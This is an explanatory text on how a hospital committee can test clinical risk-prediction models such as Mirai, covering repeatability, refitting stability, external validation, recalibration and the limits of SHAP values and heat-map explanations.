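A fair comparison on one group of patients gives a single result, and a committee needs to know whether that result would repeat. Researchers use "reproducible" for three different properties. Suppose a program estimates from a woman's mammogram that her five-year risk of breast cancer is 3.4%, and her hospital offers an MRI to women with a risk of 3% or more. First, if a technician runs the same file tomorrow, the program should give 3.4% again. Second, if the developer had trained the program on a different sample of women from the same population, it should still give her a risk close to 3.4%. Third, the score should be accurate at a hospital that supplied no training data, so that about 34 of every 1,000 women who receive it there develop breast cancer within five years.

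A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so each needs its own procedure. Many developers never test their model elsewhere. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 152 studies that had developed a machine-learning model. The researchers had tested the same model on a separate dataset in only 19 of them.

### Running the same input twice

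Most finished programs give the same answer each time they run on the same file, but a program that contains a random step may not. Delphi-2M, for example, can simulate a patient's future diagnoses one after another, and a user can estimate the ten-year risk of a disease by counting how many simulated futures include it. With 100 simulations, a patient whose risk is 10% could get an estimate anywhere from about 4% to 16%. With 10,000, the range narrows to between 9.4% and 10.6%. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices, makes the answer repeat but doesn't make it more precise.

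Differences can also arise before the model runs. A mammogram file holds the image and tags describing the machine, the view and the patient. If an update changes how the software reads a tag or resizes the image, the model receives a different input. In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran four risk programs on 113,663 British mammograms. At the first attempt, one program failed on 1,121 of them and another on two. The researchers got some of the failed files to run by changing or removing tags.

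A hospital can test repeatability by storing a few hundred examinations, including many with risks near its threshold. It runs each one twice on the live system and again after any update to the program, scanner or server. It should check the largest difference between runs and the number of patients who cross the threshold, because an average can hide one large change. Tiny rounding differences between computers are normal. A harder test compares results from two images of the same woman taken a few days apart. Her risk has hardly changed, so any large difference comes from breast positioning or machine settings.

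### Similar accuracy, different risks

*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 models that predicted cardiovascular disease in 3.6 million patients, using British family practice records. All the models did well enough across the whole population, according to Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction*, but their predictions for individual patients differed. Among patients to whom a conventional calculator gave a risk of about 10%, a random forest gave risks from 2.9% to 9.2% and a neural network from 2.4% to 7.2%.

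These differences would change treatment, because British doctors use the QRISK calculator to decide who should take statins. The University of Manchester's *Revolutionary algorithms underestimate risk to patients* reports that QRISK put 223,815 patients above a cardiovascular risk of 7.5%, and that machine learning would move 57.8% of them below it.

Both machine-learning ranges lie entirely below the conventional figure, so the difference is systematic. The likely reason is censoring, which happens when a patient leaves the data before the period ends. Suppose 1,000 patients have a ten-year risk of 10%, with events spread evenly over the decade, and half of them move to another practice after five years. The records would show 50 events among those who stay and 25 among those who leave. A model that counts everyone else as having had no event would estimate a risk of 7.5%. QRISK allows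 for censoring, but many machine-learning methods don't, and Li and colleagues advise against using models that ignore it directly for long-term risks. The 57.8% therefore partly reflects a known error that developers can avoid.

*The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* avoids this problem by comparing six versions of QRISK itself, all built on data from nearly 3.8 million patients. Each version after the first added refinements to the one before, such as further risk factors or regional differences. Most women with a risk of 9 to 10% in the first version had a risk between 4.4% and 16.3% in the last. All six versions had C-indices between 0.86 and 0.87, so the C-index could not have been used to choose between them. The decision that mattered most was whether to allow for the fall in cardiovascular disease over time, which was about 4% a year, or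 a third over ten years.

The researchers in these studies deliberately changed the method, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that chance alone can produce models that behave differently. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that are equally accurate on ordinary test data. Which one the developer gets may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed.

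In one case, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that uses records from the US Veterans Affairs health system to predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead. They used three kinds of network and five random seeds for each. On ordinary test data, the versions performed almost equally, scoring from 34.6 to 36.6 on a measure that combines the share of cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

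The researchers then shifted each patient's record in the test data by several hours, so that a routine morning blood test might appear to come from the evening. In a further test, they also removed all blood tests outside a basic panel. The remaining results stayed the same, so a model that relied on the patient's kidney function should have changed its predictions very little. Accuracy fell, and the gaps between the 15 versions widened. In two versions that differed only in their random seed, the alterations pushed some patients' predictions across each version's alarm threshold, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

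The alterations are an imperfect test of reliance on hospital routine. Kidney function varies over the day, and the removed blood tests contain real information about the patient, as the researchers acknowledge. But they tested all 15 versions with the same alterations, so these limitations cannot explain why the versions responded differently.

A committee that worries about care-process signals therefore has to test the exact version it plans to use, because results for another version of the same model may not apply. Leaving the signal out of the model's inputs may solve the problem without reducing accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained a model without the time of day and lost no accuracy on ordinary test data. Averaging several versions is a less certain remedy, since some of them may rely heavily on the unwanted signal.

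### Refitting the model many times

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, propose a check that measures how much each patient's risk depends on who happened to be in the training data. The developer carries it out as follows:

1. Use the finished model to calculate a risk for every patient in the development data.
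2. Draw a new sample of the same size from these patients at random, returning each patient to the pool after each draw. Some patients will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
3. Build a new model on this sample, repeating every step of the original work, including the choice of inputs and settings.
4. Use the new model to calculate a risk for every original patient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.

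Each patient now has one original risk and at least 200 alternatives. The developer reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the alternatives and their average distance from the original. If the hospital will act at a threshold, the developer also reports the share of refitted models that put the patient on the opposite side of it from the original model. Riley and Collins call this share the classification instability index. If the threshold were 3% and 62 of 200 refitted models put the woman whose original risk was 3.4% below it, her index would be 31%.

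An example in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, by Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), shows why the AUC can't replace this check. They used eight facts about each patient to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, with a penalised regression, which shrinks the weights to limit overfitting. They built the model once on 40,830 patients and once on a random 500 of them, 35 of whom had died. The smaller sample gave the higher AUC, 0.82 compared with 0.80. But for a patient with a risk of 20%, the refitted models' predictions ranged from about 0% to 80% with the small sample, and from 15% to 25% with the large one.

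The AUCs of the models developed on small samples mostly stayed between 0.77 and 0.82. AUC summarises how a model ranks patients across pairs, so large errors for individuals can leave it almost unchanged.

Complex methods can be as stable as regression. Riley and Collins trained a random forest on 752 of the heart attack patients with the software's default settings, and the risks from refitted forests differed from the original risks by 4.7 percentage points on average. When they limited each tree to three levels, the difference fell to 1.9 points, the same as for a penalised regression. It rose again to 4.5 points when they set aside 300 patients to correct the forest's calibration, mainly because this left fewer patients for training.

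How much instability matters depends on the threshold. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a 2026 study, gives the example of a child with a predicted risk of 20%, whose risk ranged from 10% to 30% across refitted models. The study's threshold was 8%, so the child would count as high-risk throughout that range. Riley and colleagues say that a policy such as giving statins to people with a risk above 10% can still reduce disease in the population when individual risks are unstable. That may be enough for a health ministry, but it doesn't help a doctor explain to a patient why her risk is above the threshold.

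The check can't reveal an error that every refitted model shares. All 200 versions of the pneumonia model would probably give asthma patients a low risk of death, because they would all learn from data in which those patients had received intensive care. Refitting a large image network 200 times also takes a great deal of computing. A developer without enough computing power could train ten versions with different samples and seeds, which should expose frequent changes of classification but will miss rarer ones.

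A hospital that buys a finished program can't run these tests, because it has neither the training data nor the training code. It also won't notice the problem in daily use, since its one version will give the same woman 3.4% every time. The hospital has to ask the developer for the test results.

### Mirai at other hospitals

External validation tests an unchanged model on patients from places or periods whose data were not used to build it. The researchers should also set the image processing and the threshold before the test. If they change either of these or the model after seeing the new patients' outcomes, they need another group of patients for the test.

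Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Institutional Validation of a Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model*, tested Mirai at seven hospitals in five countries. The abstract, which cancer.fr reprints, gives these C-indices:

| Hospital or health system | C-index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General | 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| Novant | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Emory | 0.77 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
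| Maccabi-Assuta | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.81 |
| Karolinska | 0.81 | 0.79 to 0.82 |
| Chang Gung | 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Barretos | 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.88 |

Only four of the seven sites were new, because Massachusetts General had supplied Mirai's training data and the first Mirai paper had already covered Karolinska and Chang Gung. Even so, few risk models have been tested so broadly. A C-index depends partly on how much the women at a site differ from one another and on how many already have a visible tumour, so the high figure at Barretos, in Brazil, doesn't mean that Mirai works best for Brazilian women.

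Later results have been lower. The American study that compared Mirai with breast density found an AUC of 0.71. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a C-index of 0.63 in Mexican women. It was 0.63 on Hologic machines, like those that produced Mirai's training images, and 0.55 on IMS machines. The interval for the IMS figure runs from 0.4 to 0.7, so the difference may not be due to the machines. Women above the threshold still had nearly three times the risk of those below it.

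### Four programs on two makes of machine

Rothwell and colleagues give a better test of the machine's effect. One of their two English sites used Philips machines and the other used GE machines. They compared Mirai with programs from iCAD, ScreenPoint and Google on 112,621 women whose screening mammograms had shown no cancer. Over the next five years, 1,225 of the women developed breast cancer.

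Under an agreement with the companies, the paper calls the programs DL-1 to DL-4 and doesn't reveal which is which:

| Program | AUC, Philips | AUC, GE | Share of later cancers in the top 4% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL-1 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 19.7% |
| DL-2 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 19.3% |
| DL-3 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 10.4% |
| DL-4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 14.9% |

Only DL-3's performance differed significantly between the two makes. Mirai's developers had trained it only on Hologic images, so its training included neither make. If Mirai is not DL-3, it performed well despite the change. A hospital can't tell from the paper whether Mirai is DL-3, so the study is more useful for judging this class of program than for choosing one.

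The top 4% of scores covers about 4,500 women, and the British programme accepts recalling roughly that share for further tests. About 5% of DL-1's top group later developed cancer, compared with 1.1% of all the women. DL-1 picked out 241 cancers and DL-2 picked out 236, but the four programs' lists overlapped only partly, and many of the cancers appeared on just one list. A hospital that replaced one program with another could therefore find about as many cancers while offering MRI to a different group of women. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in cardiovascular risk.

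All four AUCs were higher for cancers that caused symptoms before the next screening round than for those found later (0.77 and 0.69 for DL-1). Rothwell and colleagues think the programs may be picking up early signs of disease that the radiologists missed, so a clinic interested in prevention should go by the lower figure.

The study leaves out some women whom a hospital would have to assess. The researchers excluded 17,082 of 136,901 mammograms because they did not consist of exactly the four standard views, and 1,202 because of implants. None of the programs can process such mammograms. Women with large breasts often need additional images, so a clinic that relies on one of these programs needs another way to assess them.

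### Later years and other health systems

Researchers sometimes take a published design to a new hospital and train it again there. This tests whether the design works in other hands, and leaves open whether the original model would. Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Transformer*, trained a model with Delphi-2M's design on the records of 1.7 million patients at Mass General Brigham, an American system with 11 hospitals. (The test of Delphi-2M on Danish registries, by contrast, used the original model unchanged.)

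Zhu and colleagues tested the new model on patients they had held back from training. It predicted the next diagnosis with a median AUC of 0.871 across 896 diseases, compared with 0.657 for age and sex alone. But the next diagnosis typically came only 42 days later, when doctors may already have been investigating it. In a more demanding test, the model used records up to the end of 2022, skipped 2023 and predicted new diagnoses in 2024. Its median AUC fell to 0.713, and it predicted death less well than age and sex alone (0.693 against 0.716).

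Most of this fall probably comes from predicting further ahead, not from the change of year. In the held-back patients, the median AUC also declined as predictions reached further ahead, staying above 0.75 up to a year and above 0.70 at three years. Most of the 1.5 million patients in the 2024 test had contributed their earlier records to the training data, so it isn't a test on new people either.

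The best-known case of a model failing external validation is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical records company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

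STAT, a medical news site, reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, which are a care-process signal, and advised hospitals to train it on their own records before using it. The Michigan results don't apply to the new version. But a hospital that trains the model on its own records has a version nobody else has tested, so it has to validate it itself.

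A hospital also needs a test on the kind of patient it will use the model for. *No winners* (2024) compared eight lung cancer models in nine groups of patients, whose nodules were found by screening, found by chance on a scan, or suspicious enough for a biopsy. Models that read a single CT scan did well in screening but not elsewhere. Those that used several scans or added clinical data did comparatively well on nodules found by chance. All of them did poorly on the biopsied nodules, presumably because doctors had already sorted out the easy cases. The researchers had to retrain some of the models, so not every comparison tests an unchanged program. Differences in record-keeping can add to this variation. Placido and colleagues' pancreatic cancer model lost much of its accuracy when they moved it from Denmark to the VA.

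### Correcting the risks for a new hospital

A model can rank patients correctly at a new hospital and still give them the wrong risks. Suppose a breast cancer model predicts an average five-year risk of 3% at a hospital where only 1.5% of women develop the disease in that time. Its ratio of expected to observed cases (E/O) is 2. The AUC depends only on the order of the women's predicted risks, so it can't reveal this error.

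The simplest correction subtracts the same amount from everyone's log-odds, which means multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor. The observed odds are 1.5/98.5 and the predicted odds are 3/97, so the factor is about 0.49. A woman with a predicted risk of 4% has odds of 4/96, or 0.0417, which the correction reduces to 0.0205, a risk of about 2.0%. If the hospital offers MRI from 3%, she drops below the threshold, as does every woman whose original prediction was between 3% and 5.9%.

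At low risks, this is almost the same as halving the percentage. At high risks it isn't, as a prediction of 40% becomes 25% and not 20%. (Using the two averages is a shortcut. A statistician would choose the factor so that the corrected risks average exactly 1.5%.)

Without the correction, the hospital would refer women whose real risk was only 1.5%. Among women at the threshold, there would be about 66 false alarms for each cancer, instead of the 32 the hospital had agreed to accept.

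An E/O ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the predicted risks are right. Suppose a model gives half the patients a risk of 1% and the other half 9%, and the real rates are 3% and 7%. Both averages are 5%, so the ratio is exactly 1, but the model puts the two halves eight percentage points apart when the real difference is four. The calibration slope detects this error by measuring how much the actual log-odds rise for each unit rise in the predicted log-odds. It should be 1, and here it is about 0.4. Overfitted models typically have slopes below 1. Multiplying the predicted log-odds by the slope, and then shifting them so that the average predicted risk matches the observed rate, corrects the error.

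The hospital needs local outcomes for either correction, so for a five-year risk it must wait five years or use old images. In the meantime, it can use published cancer rates to correct the average risk, but not the slope. *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms* (2025) describes a breast cancer model that its developers calibrated to American cancer registry rates and that others can recalibrate to their own country's rates. However, the women who attend one clinic may differ from the national population.

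Some hospitals avoid probabilities and choose a threshold that flags a fixed share of patients. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, researchers ran Mirai on 114,229 past mammograms from their own American health system and set the threshold at the top tenth of scores. They expected about 60 cancers per 1,000 women in that group. This approach suits a clinic with a fixed number of appointments. However, it doesn't give a woman in the top tenth a risk that she can weigh against the burden of further tests, and the share above the threshold may change when the hospital buys a new scanner. (How to detect such changes after a model goes into use is a question of monitoring.)

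### How many outcome events a validation needs

The precision of a validation depends mainly on the number of patients who have the outcome. A study of 5,000 women sounds large, but if 1.5% of them develop cancer, its estimates rest on 75 cases. The next table shows the approximate 95% margins for a model whose E/O ratio is really 1 and whose AUC is really 0.70:

| Women with cancer | Women needed if 1.5% develop it | Likely range of the E/O ratio | Margin for the AUC |
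|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,300 | 0.76 to 1.32 | ±0.08 |
| 100 | 6,700 | 0.82 to 1.21 | ±0.06 |
| 200 | 13,300 | 0.87 to 1.15 | ±0.04 |
| 400 | 26,700 | 0.91 to 1.10 | ±0.03 |

The ranges for the E/O ratio are calculated from the standard error of its logarithm, which is the square root of (1 − p)/events, where p is the share of women who develop cancer. For 100 cancers this is about 0.099, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.195, so the ratio could be off by a factor of about 1.21 in either direction.

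Andaur Navarro and colleagues considered fewer than 100 events too few, and 8 of the 19 external validations in their review had fewer than that. For a model with a threshold, 200 is a more reasonable minimum. A validation with 100 cancers would reveal the doubled risks in the example above, but it could easily miss an error of 15% and would include very few cases near the threshold, where errors change decisions. A hospital that wants separate results for each ethnic group or make of scanner needs about 200 events in each.

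The committee should count women with cancer rather than examinations. In the seven-site test of Mirai, the Massachusetts General data included 25,855 examinations from 7,005 patients, according to The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model*. Several mammograms of the same woman contain less information than the same number from different women, so a formula that treats them as independent makes the margins of error too narrow.

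### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

TRIPOD+AI, a checklist that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, can help a committee read a validation study. It lists 27 items that a report on a prediction model should contain, whether the model uses regression or machine learning. Researchers should state where and when they collected the data, how they defined the outcome, how they chose the sample size and what they did about missing values. They should give the model's performance with confidence intervals, including in important subgroups, and say whether others can obtain the data and the code. If a paper omits one of these items, the committee can ask the developer for it.

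A complete report can still describe a poor study. PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues published in 2025, is a tool for judging the study itself. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, under four headings: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Judging development and evaluation separately is useful to a hospital, because a model with a weak development study may still have passed a sound external validation.

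Andaur Navarro and colleagues used the original PROBAST, which predates the AI update, and rated 148 of 171 analyses (87%) at high risk of bias. Most of the problems were in the analysis, such as too few events, poor handling of missing data and inadequate checks for overfitting. A hospital shouldn't rely on a result at high risk of bias without a better test, though the result may still be correct.

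PROBAST+AI also covers whether the study's patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use. Only the committee can judge this, because the answer depends on the hospital's own patients and equipment. For instance, a hospital with IMS machines still needs its own test of a model that was rigorously validated on Hologic mammograms.

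## Explaining the model and testing the explanation

Suppose a mammogram model passes all these tests and gives a woman a five-year risk of 4%. Her doctor sees nothing unusual on the images and asks why. Many products provide an explanation, usually a bar chart or a coloured image. Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that a second method produces them after the model has been trained. They can be wrong about the model even when the risk is right. An October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, points out that explaining a model's behaviour is not enough if the explanation is inaccurate.

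### Four different questions

People who ask for an explanation may want to know very different things, and most of them have a direct check that needs no special software:

| Question | Example | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this patient get this risk? | Why 4%, when the average is 1.5%? | None, because the answer depends on what one compares her with |
| What does the model use in general? | Does it rely on calcium deposits? | Remove them from many images and measure the loss of accuracy |
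| What would change the output? | Would the risk be lower if her blood pressure were 10 points lower? | Change the value and run the model again |
| When does the model fail? | Is it wrong more often after breast surgery? | Compare predictions with outcomes in those women |

A committee that mainly wants to know when a model fails should focus on validation data. Doctors should also be careful with explanations of what would change the output, because such explanations describe the model rather than the patient. Adding asthma to a patient's record would have lowered the pneumonia model's predicted risk without making the patient any safer.

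### Shapley values

SHAP is one of the most common methods of feature attribution, which means dividing a single prediction among the model's inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The method starts from the model's average prediction for a reference group. It then fills in the patient's own values one at a time and notes how much each one moves the average. Because the order matters, it repeats this for every possible order and gives each input its average effect:

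φⱼ = sum over S of |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

Here p is the number of inputs and S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the average prediction when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest vary as they do in the reference group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With 20 inputs there are 524,288 such sets for each input, so for most models the software estimates the sum from a sample of them.

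The credits always add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average, so they are easy to chart, but problems arise when inputs interact. Suppose two findings, A and B, are independent and each present in half of all patients, and a model gives a risk of 1 if exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. The average prediction is 0.5. For a patient with A but not B, filling in A first leaves the average at 0.5, because half the patients with A also have B. Filling in B then raises it to 1, so A gets a credit of 0 and B gets 0.5. Filling in B first reverses these credits, so averaging over the two orders gives each finding 0.25.

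| A | B | Risk | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| present | absent | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| absent | present | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| present | present | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

A doctor who sees the chart for the patient in the second row would conclude that A and the absence of B each raise the risk. An additive model could produce the same chart by starting at 0.5, adding 0.25 if A is present and subtracting 0.25 if it is absent, and doing the opposite for B. But if A turns out to be a mistake in the record, the risk falls to 0.5 in the additive model and to 0 in the interacting model. The doctor can't tell from the chart which model she has. An analyst with charts for many patients could, because A's presence would get +0.25 in half of them and −0.25 in the other half.

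Shapley interaction values separate the two models for a single patient. With two inputs, the interaction value is

½ × [v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)] = ½ × [1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5] = 0.25

The method lists this value twice, once under each input, and subtracts it from each input's ordinary credit. That leaves 0 each for A alone and B alone, so the whole rise of 0.5 is credited to the combination. In the additive model, the interaction value is 0, so A alone and B alone each keep their credit of 0.25.

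The invented lung nodule example is more realistic. If the four groups are equally common, the average risk is 14.5%. The patient whose nodule has grown after pneumonia has a risk of 8%, and SHAP assigns +5.5 percentage points to growth and −12 to pneumonia. With interaction values, the split becomes +9.5 for growth, −8 for pneumonia and −8 for the combination. Yet if the doctor deleted the pneumonia from the record, the model's output would rise by 32 points, to 40%. Neither chart shows this 32-point change, because both average over patients whose nodules have not grown.

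Beyond pairs, the lists become too long to use. With 20 inputs, there are already 1,350 credits for single inputs, pairs and triples, and a full account has over a million. Researchers have also proposed several definitions of credit for groups larger than pairs, and these can give the same triple different credits. Readers of even a short list would face the limit on interacting variables that Halford and colleagues measured.

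### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the problem goes beyond interactions. The result covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its credits sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the credit it would get on its own.

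Completeness causes trouble even in a model with one input. Suppose a program predicts death from a patient's potassium level, and both low and high levels are dangerous. The average predicted risk is 4%. If a patient with low potassium has a predicted risk of 10%, completeness requires the method to credit potassium with the difference, +6 percentage points. A patient with high potassium and the same predicted risk also gets +6, although raising potassium would lower the first patient's predicted risk and raise the second's. A third patient, whose predicted risk is exactly 4%, gets a credit of zero even if a small change in her potassium would change the prediction sharply.

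The theorem generalises this. For any behaviour near a patient and any credit, a flexible enough class of models, as neural networks usually are, contains a model with exactly that combination. Anyone who infers the behaviour from the credit alone therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss. In the potassium example a doctor would guess the right direction, but only because she already knows what potassium does, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about an unnamed texture on a mammogram.

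Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether training produces these awkward models in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images, then tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output responded to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour for inputs close to the patient's sometimes did better on tables, but no method did better on images. The image tests used single pixels, though, while a doctor looking at a heat map cares about whole regions.

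Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's survival result. That inference is not valid in general. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attribution can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes giving credit to whole groups of inputs instead. This would suit health records, where a failing kidney changes the results of several blood tests at once.

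SHAP's credits describe a plain regression correctly. For other models, SHAP still calculates as designed, but its credits describe averages that few doctors are asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In their experiments, they found the correct answer by making 20 copies of a patient's record, varying one input by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recording the outputs. A hospital can ask a vendor for a function that does the same. The test takes a fraction of a second for a model that uses tabular data, although, like Friedman's H, it can create records that no real patient could have.

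### Testing a heat map

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the output. Even a correct heat map gives only a location. A bright patch on a breast could mean the model responded to dense tissue, calcium or a fold in the skin. Some signals have no location. The scanner's signature that Badgeley and colleagues found in hip X-rays, for example, may be spread over the whole image.

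A committee can ask the developer for four tests.

In the random-weights test, the developer replaces the trained network's weights with random numbers and draws the maps again. If the new maps look much like the originals, they reflect edges in the picture rather than anything the model learned.

**Covering.** The developer covers the highlighted region, then an equally large region elsewhere. The risk should change much more in the first case.

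**Repetition.** Maps should highlight the same tissue when they come from two images of the same patient, or from two versions of the model trained with different random seeds.

To test the map with a **planted signal**, the developer adds a small mark to the images of patients with the disease, trains a model that learns to rely on the mark, and checks whether the map highlights it.

Even when a map passes all four tests, somebody still has to say what is in the highlighted region, and that interpretation needs its own test. This hardly applies to Mirai, because its unusual architecture rules out the popular Grad-CAM maps, according to Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) in *AsymMirai*. They also consider those maps unreliable.

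### AsymMirai

Donnelly and colleagues looked for an explanation of Mirai that a radiologist could state. They ran Mirai on examinations in which both sides showed the same breast, mirrored on one side. Mirai gave all of these a low risk, even when the breast contained a lesion that needed attention. They then proposed that the model compares the two breasts.

They then built AsymMirai around this idea. It keeps Mirai's image encoder, which turns each view into a grid of features, but drops the transformer that combines the views. Instead, it measures how much the features of the left and right breast differ at each location. It finds the small window with the largest difference, once in the views from above and once in the angled views, and averages the two values to get the risk score. The program can draw the window on the mammogram as a red box, which, unlike a heat map, shows exactly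 where the score came from.

The researchers trained AsymMirai on mammograms from Emory University and compared the two models on 16,314 other women there, with fewer at the longer horizons:

| Period | AsymMirai, AUC | Mirai, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

At five years AsymMirai kept about three quarters of Mirai's advantage over chance. (Mirai's own figure is lower than the 0.77 that Yala and colleagues reported for Emory. They had included diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order when they already suspect something, and removing these lowered the five-year AUC from 0.76 to 0.71.)

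A simple idea therefore achieves much of Mirai's accuracy, but the two models' scores agree less closely than their AUCs suggest. The correlation between the scores is about 0.7, so AsymMirai accounts for only about half of the variation in Mirai's scores. AsymMirai also fell further behind among African American women, with a five-year AUC of 0.61 compared with Mirai's 0.68. The paper's most striking result, a three-year AUC of 0.92, deserves little weight because it comes from 183 women for whom the box stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next, and at most five of them developed cancer.

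The red box is still useful. AsymMirai gave one woman without cancer a high score because her breast was poorly positioned. Mirai also gave her a high score, in the 84th percentile, but only AsymMirai's box would have let a radiologist see the cause and discount the score. The box can't show how the two breasts differ, because the features come from Mirai's encoder and nobody has named them.

### The mirroring experiment

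Donnelly told RSNA that his team had discovered that Mirai "uses comparisons between the left and right sides". The paper states more cautiously that Mirai does not rely on this alone. A Chicago experiment published the year before bears directly on the question. Omoleye, Woodard and colleagues (2023) ran Mirai on 6,435 mammograms from 2,096 women at high risk, as reported in *External Evaluation of a Mammography-based Deep Learning Model for Predicting Breast Cancer*. Allegretto's *AI model uses diverse data to predict breast cancer* describes their next steps in detail.

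In positive mirroring, the researchers replaced the images of the unaffected breast with mirror images of the affected one. In negative mirroring, they replaced the images of the affected breast with mirror images of the unaffected one. Both procedures remove any left-right difference, but only positive mirroring keeps the images of the breast with the cancer, or with whatever precedes it.

| | If Mirai used only left-right differences | If Mirai used only signs in the affected breast | Result |
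|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mirroring | ranking lost | ranking kept | performance unaffected |
| Negative mirroring | ranking lost | ranking lost | AUC 0.51 at one year and 0.56 at five |

With the original images, the AUCs were 0.71 and 0.65. The sharp drop under negative mirroring fits both explanations, but the result of positive mirroring is hard to reconcile with the idea that Mirai ranks women by asymmetry. Omoleye and colleagues think Mirai may detect premalignant or early malignant changes in the breast itself.

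Donnelly and colleagues saw low scores when they mirrored their own images, which could be consistent with the Chicago team's unchanged AUC. If mirroring lowers everyone's score but keeps the women in the same order, Mirai will score them all as low-risk and still have the same AUC. Asymmetry would then raise or lower the score, while signs in the affected breast would determine how the women rank. But this works only if the Chicago team also mirrored the images of women without cancer. If they didn't, the mirrored cancers must have kept their high scores, and the two experiments contradict each other.

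A developer could largely settle whether Mirai relies on comparing the two breasts, and the test would take little work. For every woman, with or without cancer, the developer would copy the image of the left breast onto the right, then the right onto the left, and publish Mirai's scores as well as the AUCs. Some doubt would remain, since no real woman has two identical breasts and Mirai's training data included no such pairs. Meanwhile, a hospital should not tell patients or doctors that Mirai works by comparing the two sides, because a radiologist who believed that might dismiss a high score when the breasts look alike.

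### A rival explanation from calcium deposits

In November 2025 another group studied Mirai's encoder, which describes each mammogram view with 512 numbers, or features. *Using Explainable AI to Characterize Features in the Mirai Mammographic Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model* (2025) matched these features with what radiologists see at the same places on the mammogram. The researchers picked 18 features that respond to calcifications (small deposits of calcium) and 18 that respond to masses. They then predicted cancer from each set alone and called the resulting models CalcMirai and MassMirai.

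For cancers found more than six months after the mammogram, CalcMirai had a five-year AUC of 0.66, the same as Mirai, while MassMirai had 0.57. Radiologists who reviewed the calcification features confirmed that Mirai uses benign calcifications too. For one-year prediction in all screened women, where many of the cancers are already visible, Mirai was better than both, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.76 and 0.74.

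Two simple models, one based on asymmetry and one on calcifications, each come close to Mirai's accuracy in at least one comparison, but they can't both be the whole explanation. If a simple model predicts as well as Mirai, the information it uses is sufficient for that accuracy, but Mirai may use something else that is correlated with that information. To test whether Mirai needs the calcification features, researchers would have to disable them inside Mirai and measure how far the AUC falls. Erasing the calcifications from the images would be an even better test.

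The accounts may also overlap, because a cluster of calcium in one breast is both a sign in that breast and a difference between the two breasts. Calcifications would remain after positive mirroring, so they are a good candidate for at least part of what Mirai responded to in Chicago.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single features are hard to interpret because one feature often responds to several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to separate these patterns. It converts the encoder's 512 numbers into a much longer list, perhaps several thousand entries, nearly all of which are zero for any one image. Training penalises both errors in reconstructing the original numbers from this list and entries that aren't zero. Ideally, each entry then stands for one pattern that a radiologist could recognise.

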